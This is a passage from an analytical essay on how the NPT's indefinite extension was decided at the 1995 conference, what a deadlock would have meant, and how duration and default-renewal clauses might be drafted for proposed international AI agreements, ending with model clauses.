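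Russia wanted to hold up all the rules of procedure until rule 28.3, on the extension vote, was settled, which would have kept the conference from starting work. Its partners feared that the tactic would backfire and persuaded it to back down. The conference opened under provisional rules that left out rule 28.3. On 26 April Dhanapala told reporters that the two sides were "very strongly entrenched".

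The parties adopted rule 28.3 only on 10 May, the day voting was due to start, and left open whether the ballot would be secret. The conference attached two sets of voting instructions to its rules. Under the first, each ballot paper would carry the state's name, and the secretariat would publish how each state had voted after every round. Under the second, the ballot papers would be anonymous and the secretariat would publish only the totals. Choosing between the two required a majority of those present and voting. Dhanapala and Rydell write that the outcome of such a vote will remain "tantalizingly obscure".

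In a secret ballot, any of the 104 governments that sponsored Canada's proposal could have done so to please Washington and then voted for something else. Western diplomats may have worried about this more than they admitted, since they fought hard for an open vote while claiming to have a majority.

### A ballot that fails at 89 to 86

By the 5 May deadline, the conference had three proposals. Canada's would have extended the treaty indefinitely, with nothing attached. Mexico's would have done the same but added recommendations on a test ban, nuclear disarmament, security assurances and stronger reviews. Indonesia and its partners proposed a rolling extension (L.3). According to ACRONYM, a vote could have been "extremely messy" because Mexico's text would have drawn away some of Canada's sponsors.

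The following hypothetical example assumes that the talks on disarmament commitments have collapsed and that all 175 states at the conference vote. The number of states and the 90 votes needed are real, but the results are invented.

| Ballot | Canada's text | Mexico's text | L.3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70 | 45 | 60 | No majority, and Mexico's text drops out |
| Second | 89 | Eliminated | 86 | No majority, and L.3 drops out |
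| Third, if nobody changes sides | 89 | Eliminated | Eliminated | No majority |

In the first ballot, 115 states vote for indefinite extension but split between two texts. If the conference had voted yes or no on each text, all 115 could have supported both. Assuming 60 votes for L.3 is not extreme, because ACRONYM estimated that a group of non-aligned states, possibly as many as a third of the 178 parties (about 59), would not have accepted indefinite extension without the other commitments. The second ballot requires a stronger assumption, that 26 of Mexico's 45 supporters would prefer a rolling extension to Canada's text.

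The same result is easier to imagine if the first-ballot totals of Mexico's text and L.3 are reversed. L.3 then drops out, 19 of its 45 supporters move to Canada's text and 26 to Mexico's, and the second ballot is again 89 to 86. Every state has now voted for indefinite extension, but the conference still has no decision. The conference's rules also prohibited separate votes on part of a proposal, so nobody could have asked for a vote on only the one sentence both sides accepted.

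In either version, Canada's text would have been the only proposal on the third ballot. States could have voted for it or withheld their votes, but the rules gave them no way to vote against it. It would have needed only one of the other 86 states to change its mind. If none had, the elimination rule, read literally, would have removed Canada's text, because the only proposal on the ballot would also have been the one with the fewest votes. Dhanapala would almost certainly have rejected that reading, because another rule required voting to continue until a proposal won. The parties could also have put a new proposal on the ballot, such as a merger of the Canadian and Mexican texts, but admitting it would again have taken 90 votes.

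A deadlock like this would have been hard to sustain. With 175 votes cast and two proposals left, both would have fallen short of the 90 needed for a majority only if the result was 89 to 86 or 88 to 87. At 89 to 86, a single government switching to the leading side would have produced a majority. The more vulnerable governments would have faced enormous pressure to switch, at least in an open ballot.

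Abstentions were more dangerous. If 15 of the 175 states had not voted, a proposal could have led by 89 to 71 and still failed. That many abstentions was plausible, because fourteen Arab states were acting as a bloc over Israel's nuclear weapons and North Korea announced on 9 May that it would take no part in adopting decisions. Some of the Arab states might have voted anyway, since Jordan was a sponsor of L.3. But a group of this size could have blocked a proposal with an 18-vote lead without agreeing on any alternative.

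The losing side could also have walked out. If the 86 states in the example had left, the remaining 89 would have been one short of the quorum, and any state could have requested a roll call to establish this. The remaining states could not have adopted anything by consensus either, because consensus on the extension required the same quorum.

### Fallback plans and a recess

The nuclear-weapon states do not seem to have prepared for a conference that could not decide. ACRONYM writes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia expected a confrontation, then a vote they would win, then a period of repairing relations while tempers cooled. In the 2018 discussions summarised by Onderco and Nuti, former diplomats confirmed that the nuclear-weapon states were ready to call a vote if necessary. Before the conference, Western delegations had concentrated on lobbying and voting mechanisms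 and not worked out a package that could bring the two sides together.

They had some room to compromise. Specialists at the 1993 workshop had advised Washington to treat broad support for an unlimited series of fixed periods as a success, though this was not official policy. According to ACRONYM, a 25-year rolling extension "may have been" the American fallback, but Russia firmly opposed it. Onderco and Nuti write that Dhanapala had favoured such an extension. By November 1994 the United States had also decided that it would have to make some concessions. It was willing to offer stronger promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but never needed to. All of these were ways to win a majority or a consensus, not plans for the treaty if neither could be reached.

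The most likely outcome of a deadlock was a recess. Rule 28.3 prohibited the parties from closing the conference before they had made the decision, but not from suspending it. Under the general rules, any state could move to suspend a meeting, and the delegates had to vote on the motion at once, without debate. The motion needed only a majority of those present and voting. Suspending the whole conference for several months was a bigger step than suspending a meeting, and someone might have objected that it was a matter of substance. Dhanapala would then have ruled on the objection, subject to an appeal decided by the same kind of majority. A motion to suspend the conference could therefore still have passed even if no extension proposal could get 90 votes.

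In 1994 Bunn thought that until negotiators had agreed on at least the scope and duration of a nuclear test ban, there might be too few votes "to do anything but recess the extension conference". By April 1995 the test ban was less of an obstacle, because negotiations were under way and several nuclear-weapon states had dropped unpopular demands. If the parties had still waited for a finished treaty, the recess would probably have lasted well into 1996, because the draft still contained about a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed wording at the end of the 1995 negotiating session, according to ACRONYM.

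Much could have gone wrong during a recess. China carried out a nuclear test on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference ended, and France announced on 13 June that it would resume testing. ACRONYM quotes a Western diplomat's account that the Chinese test was originally planned for early May and that it took some effort to have it postponed until after the conference. A recess would have given both governments a reason to wait longer, but if they had gone ahead, states that were already dissatisfied could still have withheld their votes. A recess on the terms suggested by Libya and Syria, who wanted Israel to join the treaty first, might never have ended.

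The rule against closing the conference also complicates the more careful version of the lapse reading, in which the treaty ends when the conference closes without a decision. Supporters of the lapse reading would have had to argue that a suspended conference with no prospect of resuming had in effect closed. They could fairly have added that rules of procedure cannot keep a treaty in force. But for months, perhaps years, nobody could have identified the day the treaty ended.

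### If the conference had broken up for good

Few people wrote down what they expected after an outright failure, though the participants in the 1993 workshop came closest. According to Chrzanowski, they thought that if the parties decided on no extension, or only a short one, some technically advanced states that had given up nuclear weapons "may begin to rethink their options". They also feared that other agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, could start to unravel. Bunn warned about slightly different cases. He expected states to prepare for a possible weapons programme as a hedge after a two-year extension, and he feared that states on the losing side of a narrow vote might withdraw in anger. Although he did not say so, both dangers would plausibly have followed a deadlock too.

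The rest is inference. Governments that wanted to keep the treaty, including all three depositaries, would probably have declared at once that they considered it still in force. A declaration signed by the 104 sponsors of Canada's proposal would have been useful evidence of how most of the parties understood the treaty, though not a decision under Article X.2.

A government that wanted to leave could have argued that the treaty had lapsed. A cautious one might also have given the three months' notice required for withdrawal, in case the treaty was still in force. North Korea was an obvious candidate to leave. It had started to withdraw in 1993, suspended the process, and by 1995 claimed a "special status" under the treaty. Other states might have withdrawn in protest. Dhanapala and Rydell, discussing the years after the extension, warned that dissatisfied states could leave the treaty even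 if they did not want nuclear weapons.

Hedging would probably have been slower and quieter than withdrawal. Bunn listed Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and several other countries as able to make nuclear weapons but choosing not to. Most of them had security ties to the United States, and a failed vote would not have changed that immediately. Bunn was more worried about north-east Asia. He thought that if North Korea continued to refuse full inspections, Japan and South Korea might eventually feel they needed their own nuclear weapons. Doubt about whether the treaty still bound North Korea would have increased that risk.

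Inspections were the most immediate practical problem. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under Article III, provides for each agreement to stay in force as long as the state is a party to the NPT. The legal basis for inspections would therefore have been in the same doubt as the treaty itself. Nothing would have changed if the treaty was read as continuing, but if it was read as having lapsed, a state could have turned inspectors away without breaching its safeguards agreement, which would have ended with the treaty.

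Most states would probably have let the inspectors stay. The main exporters of nuclear technology had agreed in 1992 to make new supplies conditional on full safeguards, so a country that ended inspections would have risked its access to imported fuel and equipment. That risk would have given states with imported reactors a good reason to keep accepting inspections, but it would have had much less effect on a government that was already under sanctions or had little nuclear trade to lose.

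## How the extension was adopted without a vote

By the end of the second week, Dhanapala expected some form of indefinite extension and put most of his effort into what would accompany it. The result was a package of three decisions and a resolution, which the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May 1995. The extension decision states that a majority for indefinite extension "exists", which is not quite what Article X.2 requires. The promises in the rest of the package also raised the question of whether the extension depends on them.

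### South Africa's yardstick

On 19 April, the third day of the conference, Nzo announced that South Africa would support indefinite extension. He also called for stronger reviews and for a declaration of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament, to serve as a "yardstick" for how well the parties were carrying out the treaty. Dhanapala and Rydell count this among the defining moments of the conference.

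The proposal addressed the main reason for wanting a shorter extension. Many non-nuclear states feared that they would lose their leverage over the nuclear-weapon states if the treaty became permanent. Dhanapala thought they could keep that leverage, or even increase it, if the reviews measured progress against agreed standards. He asked the South African delegation to start drafting two papers, one on the principles and one on the reviews.

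On 21 April Mexico circulated a list of disarmament goals and review reforms that it wanted "annexed to whatever decision is adopted", so it had not yet committed itself to a particular length of extension. By 5 May it had turned the list into its own proposal for indefinite extension.

Dhanapala negotiated the package in a group called the Presidential Consultations, which he modelled on one Shaker had used at the 1985 review. He chose 25 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the political groups and the principal officers of the conference. The group included Indonesia, Malaysia, Iran and Egypt but not Nigeria, Syria or Jordan, all three of which later recorded objections or reservations.

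Dhanapala relied on the coordinators to keep the other delegations informed, and on 11 May he told the conference that they had assured him they had done so. This has some bearing on the legal question, because a delegation's silence is stronger evidence of consent if the delegation knew what it was being asked to accept.

### The package of 8 May

According to the verbatim record of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, Dhanapala named the sponsors of the three rival proposals just before the adoption. Canada had submitted its text on behalf of 103 parties, and eight more signed later. Indonesia and ten others had submitted the rolling proposal, which gained three more sponsors. Mexico had submitted its text alone.

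Dhanapala and Rydell count 104 co-sponsors for Canada's proposal. The difference from the other count of 103 may come from whether Canada itself is included. Eight late signatures brought the total to 111 or 112, at least 21 more than the 90 that Article X.2 required.

On 5 May, the day of the deadline, Dhanapala met Ali Alatas, the Indonesian foreign minister. Alatas wanted the documents on principles and on reviews to refer to each other more explicitly. Indonesia was leading the campaign for a rolling extension, so his interest in the package suggested that a vote might be avoided.

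On 8 May Dhanapala told the conference that none of the three proposals had consensus, and it agreed to wait 48 hours. Later that day he outlined his own package to the political groups. With the resolution that joined it at the last minute, it had four parts:

| Text | Main content | Status, according to Dhanapala |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision 1, on reviews | A review every five years, with preparatory meetings beforehand that deal with substance as well as procedure | Politically binding |
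| Decision 2, on principles and objectives | Goals for disarmament, non-proliferation, safeguards, nuclear-weapon-free zones, security assurances and peaceful uses | Politically binding |
| Decision 3, on extension | Indefinite extension | Legally binding |
| Resolution on the Middle East | A call for all states in the region to join the treaty, and for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Part of the treaty's political foundation |

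The nuclear-weapon states did most of their bargaining over Decision 2. ACRONYM reports that they kept out a general timetable for disarmament but had to accept a three-part "programme of action". The programme called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 (the only part with a date), early negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with their elimination as the "ultimate goal".

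Mexico also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to stop testing until the test ban took effect. France and China got this reduced to a promise of "utmost restraint".

### The Middle East resolution

On 9 May fourteen Arab states introduced a draft resolution that called on Israel by name to join the treaty. This could have wrecked the plan to avoid a vote, because Dhanapala needed those states not to object. The parties could not agree to name Israel alone, or to name it along with Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the other states in the region still outside the treaty. Egypt's ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, asked Dhanapala to find a solution, and Dhanapala asked the conference for another 24 hours.

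The compromise used language from one of the review committees and called on "those remaining States not Parties" to join. The Arab states would not sponsor the weaker text, so Dhanapala asked Graham, who was now on the US delegation, whether the three depositaries would sponsor it instead, and they agreed.

The sponsors submitted the draft on 10 May, and delegations received it only the next morning, in English. The conference waived its 24-hour rule to act on it. Iran objected to the draft's reference to the Middle East peace process. A last-minute amendment credited "other efforts" as well, but Iran still put its reservations about the reference on record.

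Dhanapala did not believe the conference would have adopted the extension without a vote if the Arab states had been left dissatisfied. He could probably still have got it through on a vote. The number of countries sponsoring Canada's proposal exceeded the required majority by more than fourteen, so it would have kept its majority even if some of the fourteen Arab states had been sponsors and had withdrawn.

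### A little after noon on 11 May

The meeting opened at 12.10 p.m., more than two hours late. Dhanapala read out Article X.2 and went through the three rival proposals and his own three drafts. He said it was "clear that a majority exists" for the purposes of the article, and that the drafts had the conference's "general support", so there would be no need to vote. He said he would take it that the conference could adopt them "if I hear no objection".

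Nobody objected, and Dhanapala and Rydell recall that the gavel came down "with remarkable speed". Dhanapala then said he understood that the sponsors of the three earlier proposals would not press them, and the conference adopted the Middle East resolution in the same way. Twelve delegations explained their positions, and the meeting was over by 1.50 p.m.

The wording of the extension decision had changed over the previous few days. Dhanapala's draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus, that in terms of Article X.2 a majority exists", and added that the treaty would "accordingly continue in force indefinitely". Some states would not accept the words "by consensus", because they wanted to distinguish a consensus for indefinite extension from an agreement that a majority wanted it. The words had been removed by 9 May. In the adopted version, the conference decides that the treaty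 "shall continue in force indefinitely", in accordance with Article X.2, because "a majority exists among States Party to the Treaty" for extending it indefinitely.

This allowed a government that disliked indefinite extension to let the decision pass, since it had to accept only that most of the others wanted it. ACRONYM called the device clever because some governments could claim a victory for consensus at home, while others could say they had merely agreed with a fact.

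The redrafting also improved the text legally, whether or not anyone intended it to. In the first version, the conference decides that a majority exists, and the treaty's continuation follows from that. In the final version, the conference decides, because a majority exists, that the treaty will continue. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the decision as "a simple statement of fact", which understates it, since Article X.2 called for a decision and a statement of fact alone would not have been one.

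People soon blurred the distinction between adopting the extension without a vote and adopting it by consensus. China's ambassador called the decision "unanimous" within minutes, and Canada's said that the parties had acted "as one". Dhanapala had taken the phrase "by consensus" out of the draft, but he and Rydell use it at one point to describe the extension's adoption.

### What the dissenters said

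Malaysia's ambassador was the most direct, stating "categorically" that the decision did not have the consensus of the conference. He would have preferred a secret ballot, so that states could "decide with their conscience", and believed it would have produced a different outcome. He complained that the other side had "bandied about" numbers to intimidate governments committed to disarmament, and that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche".

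Nigeria recorded its "inability to support" the extension but said it could not stand in the way of the majority. It thought that "in a free and fair vote" several other parties would also have preferred 25-year rolling periods. It believed that a permanent treaty with no disarmament timetable would remove the urgency from disarmament negotiations and put off the elimination of nuclear weapons to a remote future.

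Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty and opened its nuclear installations to inspection. It rejected the Middle East resolution for the same reason. Egypt was more positive about the resolution, but it objected that an indefinite extension would bind the Arab states for ever while Israel had no similar obligation.

Some of these statements sound like votes against the extension. But Syria, Nigeria, Iran, Egypt and Jordan also referred to the majority as a fact:

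| Delegation | On the majority | On the extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syria | Spoke of the reasons that had "prompted the majority of States" to decide as they did | Could not agree to it unless Israel joined |
| Jordan | Had "deferred to the wishes of the majority" | Still thought the rolling proposal the best solution |
| Malaysia | Denied that there was consensus and thought a secret ballot would have gone differently | Preferred fixed periods |
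| Nigeria | Referred to "the majority of the States Parties that opted for indefinite extension" | Could not support it but would not block it |
| Iran | Said that a majority "was eventually achieved", through heavy lobbying | Called it conditional |
| Egypt | Said that the conference had "demonstrated majority support" | Could not support it |

None of the six had objected when Dhanapala gave them the chance. They were probably unwilling to force a vote they expected to lose, especially when doing so might have put the promises in the other decisions at risk. Jordan came close to saying so when it gave the "positive elements" in the package as one of its reasons for going along.

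### Whether this was a decision by a majority

Article X.2 provides that the decision "shall be taken by a majority of the Parties". On a strict reading, a majority has not decided anything just by holding the same opinion. Suppose a company's rules require a majority of all its shareholders to approve a merger. The chairman holds up a letter of support signed by well over half of them, asks whether anyone objects to the merger, hears no objection and declares it approved. Most people would accept the result, though a careful lawyer might still have preferred a vote.

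The lack of objections would not have been enough by itself to show that a majority supported the extension. Under Article X.2 an abstention has the effect of a vote against, so it would be odd to count a delegation that kept quiet as a supporter. ACRONYM counts 174 of the 178 parties as taking part in the decision without formal opposition, one fewer than attended the conference. The missing party was probably North Korea, which had said that it would not take part. But the 174 include Syria, Nigeria, Malaysia and Egypt, which made clear within two hours that they did not support the extension. The decision therefore needed other evidence of 90 supporters, which Canada's list of sponsors offered.

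The list is imperfect evidence of how governments would have voted. The conference had adopted a detailed balloting procedure only the day before and never used it, so no government's support was tested in a vote. Some sponsors might have deserted in a secret ballot, as Malaysia evidently believed. The sponsors had also signed Canada's text, not Dhanapala's, whose preamble mentioned the other decisions. A government could in principle have wanted the extension alone and disliked the package.

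I think these objections are weak, because Canada's text and Dhanapala's had the same legal effect and no sponsor is known to have complained about the substitution.

 

At least 22 of the 111 sponsors would have had to be insincere to bring the number below 90. That count excludes supporters who were not sponsors, such as South Africa, which told the conference that it felt "able to support" indefinite extension. Support given under diplomatic pressure is still support. Article X.2 does not require a ballot, secret or otherwise, and the conference's rules required delegates to exhaust the search for consensus before voting.

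Five governments that had reservations about the result, and good reason to question the majority, acknowledged it on the record. Their admissions are probably the best evidence that the majority existed. The decision therefore seems to meet the requirement of Article X.2, although a roll call would have left less room for dispute.

Proof that the extension lacked a majority would mean that the conference closed on 12 May 1995 without a valid decision, which would reopen the question of whether the treaty had lapsed. But after three decades of inspections and reviews, hardly any government could credibly argue that it had.

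### Iran's "conditional" extension

Iran raised a different objection. Its ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, accepted that the treaty had been extended, but he called the decisions on principles and reviews "part and parcel of the extension decision" and said they had made possible "the conditional indefinite extension" of the treaty. Indonesia's ambassador said the three decisions were equally important and formed a package, and Egypt included the Middle East resolution in that package.

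Graham told a press conference the same day that only the extension was legally binding. The decisions on principles and reviews were "politically binding", and the negotiators had designed the extension to be unconditional, according to ACRONYM.

Dhanapala used the same two labels but did not mean that governments could ignore the political promises. Dhanapala and Rydell explain that these promises gave the permanent treaty a political foundation as well as a legal one. In his closing statement on 12 May, Dhanapala tried to play down the argument, saying that it was "less important to debate what is legally binding and what is politically binding" than to carry out what the parties had agreed.

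Whether the promises were legal conditions of the extension matters if one is broken. A legal condition could have delayed the extension until the nuclear-weapon states kept their promises, or ended it if they broke them. The extension decision provides for neither. Its preamble takes note of the other decisions, but its operative sentence gives only one reason for the treaty's continuation, that a majority of the parties wanted it.

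The package also names no one to judge whether a condition has failed. The review conferences would be the natural choice, but they reach their conclusions by consensus, so a nuclear-weapon state could block a finding against itself. Most of the promises would also be hard to judge. ACRONYM pointed out that an "ultimate goal" can mean either the most important goal or the last one on the list, which might never be reached.

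On Graham's earlier argument, a majority had no power to attach such conditions anyway. Legally, then, the case for a conditional extension is weak.

The claim is much stronger as history. Many non-aligned governments would not have let the extension through without the other decisions, as Dhanapala said. Nasseri may have meant little more than this. South Africa, which had proposed the principles, described the decisions as an "interlinked" framework, but in the same speech asked all states to act on them without "conditionality". It wanted the promises kept without anyone using a broken one as an excuse.

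Soon after the extension, China carried out a nuclear explosion in May and France decided in June to resume testing. Non-nuclear states accused both of breaking the promise of "utmost restraint". China replied that it was exercising utmost restraint. Senior British officials dismissed some of the outrage as "sheer hypocrisy" because, in their view, everyone in New York had known what "utmost restraint" meant. ACRONYM's account of this quarrel mentions no government that thought the extension was no longer valid.

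The non-aligned states set up a standing committee on disarmament on 7 June 1995 to watch the nuclear-weapon states more closely. The committee, chaired by Indonesia, was to monitor how the parties carried out the treaty and the promises made at the conference.

A party that believes the bargain has failed can still try to withdraw under Article X.1. Dhanapala and Rydell quote a later warning from Graham that failure to meet the obligations in the principles would "endanger the permanent status of the NPT". Graham had not necessarily changed his mind, because a treaty with no end date can still lose members.

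### The promises at the 2026 Review Conference

On 12 May, the 1995 conference failed to agree on a review of the treaty, mainly because of differences over disarmament, so the strengthened review process began without one. The conferences of 2000 and 2010 reached agreement and added commitments. The next three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed outcome.

The dispute in 2015 was the one most closely tied to the 1995 package. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, recall that the United States blocked consensus that year over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Such a zone was one of the aims of the 1995 resolution. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

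In 2026 the last obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus, without having put the draft forward for adoption. He told reporters, "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus".

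Viet had a harder task than Dhanapala in one respect. Both presidents had to judge whether anyone in the room would object, but Dhanapala had a majority to fall back on, and Article X.2 allowed a majority to decide the extension. Review conferences customarily decide by consensus, so a majority would not have been enough to adopt Viet's draft.

The drafts still reflected the old argument over what the extension had been given in return for. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the initial version included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Several delegations had said much the same in 1995, including China, which insisted that the extension must not perpetuate the nuclear-weapon states' "prerogative". The final version omitted the principle, and a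 critic who compared the last two drafts in InDepthNews (2026) listed it among the disarmament commitments that had disappeared by then.

The deletion has no legal effect, since the parties never adopted the draft, and even the final version still referred to the disarmament obligation in Article VI. But it suggests that a statement which helped make the extension acceptable in 1995 had become hard to include in an agreed text.

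The drafts preserved the 1995 promises in part. The first gave the Middle East resolution its own section, as Elbahtimy points out in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). The final one would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The UN Secretariat had also prepared a 19-page background paper for the conference, *Implementation of the resolution on the Middle East* (2026).

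On the final day the United States tried to save the draft's paragraphs on the review process by moving them into a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking out one part of a package. In 1995 the parties had put their bargain into separate texts but adopted them all together, so no group had to trust the others to deliver its share later. The American proposal would have secured the review reforms without any agreement on disarmament or the Middle East, and Viet found no consensus for it.

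Four days after the 2026 review conference ended, Egypt's foreign ministry still described the 1995 Middle East resolution as a pivotal part of the deal that had allowed the treaty's extension (Sada El-Balad, *مصر تعرب عن أسفها لعدم التوافق على وثيقة مؤتمر مراجعة*, 2026). The ministry said the outcomes of earlier conferences, above all the resolution, remained in effect. It did not suggest that the extension had lapsed because the weapons-free zone the resolution called for does not exist, and it called the treaty central to international security and urged the states still outside it to join.

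Viet called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told governments to take it very seriously, but reminded them that their "legal commitments and obligations under this Treaty remain". The parties agreed to hold the next review in 2031.

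## How to write the no-decision default of an AI agreement

Some recent proposals for AI agreements never call for a decision on renewal, so they need no rule for a failure to decide. Others plan for a later decision on duration but, like Article X.2, do not say what happens if the parties cannot make it. A few short paragraphs of treaty text would close that gap. Choosing the default is harder, because limits on AI can go out of date quickly, but losing them suddenly could be dangerous.

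### What AI texts now provide on duration

The final clauses of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2024) set no end date and require no vote on renewal. A party can leave at any time without giving a reason. Its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month period ends, so the notice lasts three to four months.

If the parties disagreed about whether to keep the convention, it would stay in force for those that had not left. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so a single government could stop the others from adding an end date.

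The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article XV, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", and the drafting notes quote the same words from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state must give 12 months' notice to leave. The team wanted barriers to leaving because if one state left to race for superintelligence, others could follow. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), separate articles cover amendments and disputes.

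An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit the computing power developers may use to train AI. Its article on entry into force and withdrawal sets no end date either. The withdrawal terms use the NPT's "extraordinary events" test but require six months' notice instead of three.

Under all three texts, a failed meeting would leave the agreement as it was. Problems arise with proposals that leave a decision for the parties to make later.

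*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement to limit training "should end after 5 years". A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits during those years. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, "they may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

If the parties agree neither to extend the agreement nor to terminate it, the words "should end after 5 years" suggest that it lapses. But Finke also gives the parties the option of agreeing to terminate it, which they would not need if it lapsed by itself. A government that wanted the limits to continue could argue that this option must have some purpose. Bunn made much the same argument about the plural "periods" in Article X.2. Finke also does not say whether the parties could extend a second time.

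Finke was making a short recommendation, not drafting a treaty, so it would be unfair to hold his wording to a legal standard. Still, he had surveyed the end clauses of several treaties, including the NPT, and he called the NPT's first 25 years an "initial duration" without mentioning the dispute over what would have followed them, which even a careful writer can easily miss.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint laboratory, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The draft treaty sets up an "interim arrangement", with definitive arrangements due within five years of the first AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

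The draft has no rule for what happens if members reach the deadline without agreeing on definitive arrangements. The word "interim" suggests that the laboratory's mandate would run out, but members could equally argue that an interim arrangement lasts until something replaces it. The deadline is also uncertain, because an expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived. If the committee could not agree, members would not know whether the five years had started.

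Under the voting rules, the members could also argue about whether the United States was entitled to adopt the definitive arrangements by itself. Votes follow equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founding members would hold 15% between them, and other countries and companies would hold the rest, though companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the vote share, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. The draft lists treaty amendments as major decisions but does not list adoption of the definitive arrangements.

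If the threshold were two thirds of the equity, the nine founders would barely meet it with 67%, and losing a founder with a 1% stake would leave them short. This assumes the companies' shares still count toward the total, which the draft does not settle. Under Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits this. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but these details would decide whether the laboratory still existed after a deadlock.

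### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have written down much less. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. The quoted passages set no term for the dialogue or the channel, and no consequence for a missed meeting.

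On 20 November, President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had given details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only to a "major military operation". Without a text, nobody can tell which version the two presidents accepted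 or how long it lasts.

### Treaties that state their own default

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, has a much clearer clause. Under Article XIV, as reproduced in NTI's *New START Treaty*, the treaty "shall remain in force for 10 years" unless a new agreement replaces it sooner. The parties can extend it by no more than five years. If they make no decision, the treaty ends after ten years.

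The United States and Russia nearly let New START lapse in 2021. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and they agreed to extend it on 3 February 2021, two days before its term ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The extended treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. The suspension did not change the end date, but it shows that a clear duration clause cannot make a government comply before the treaty ends.

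New START had only two parties, so its drafters did not have to set a quorum or decide how to count absent members. An AI laboratory with a dozen members would have more in common with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, Euratom, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed to build together. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, has the text of their 2006 agreement. Article 24 gives it an initial duration of 35 years and works backwards from the end:

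| Latest time | What must happen |
| --- | --- |
| End of year 27 | The Council, on which all the members sit, sets up a committee to advise on an extension |
| One year later | The committee reports |
| End of year 29 | The Council decides by unanimity whether to extend, and otherwise arranges the shutdown |
| Years 31 to 35 | The organisation deactivates its facilities |

The Council may add no more than ten years in total. If it cannot agree, the agreement ends after 35 years, so one member can prevent an extension. The depositary, the Director-General of the IAEA, must then notify the parties that the agreement has ended.

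The ITER Agreement has two smaller gaps. It does not say whether the Council could still extend the agreement after missing its deadline in year 29. A late extension would probably survive in practice, since it would need every member's support. The agreement also gives members no way to force a binding ruling on a dispute. A member can ask for mediation, which must start within 30 days and finish within another 60, but the dispute goes to arbitration only if the parties to it agree. That matters little for ITER, which has six years between the deadline and the end date. An AI agreement with only a few weeks between the vote and the end date would need someone who could give a binding answer.

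A treaty can also state clearly that it continues unless someone acts to end it. Finke describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and had a minimum term of about 14 years. After that, it stayed in force unless a signatory gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Few governments would want one member to have that power over an AI agreement, but drafters could keep the same default and require a majority to end it.

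### Three model clauses

The clauses below are for an imaginary AI laboratory run by 12 states, with a decision due by 30 June 2029. Under each clause, the members vote on a single question, so supporters of different extension lengths cannot split their votes. A decision requires seven votes, a majority of all the members.

This clause continues the agreement unless the members end it:

> 1. This Agreement continues in force after 24:00 UTC on 30 June 2029 unless a majority of all Members votes to end it at that time. "All Members" means every Member on the Depositary's roll on 1 May 2029, whether or not it votes. If there are twelve, the majority is seven.
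> 2. A vote counts only if the Member signs it and the Depositary receives it between 1 and 31 May 2029. No meeting is necessary. The dates in this Article stay the same even if a meeting is suspended or never held.
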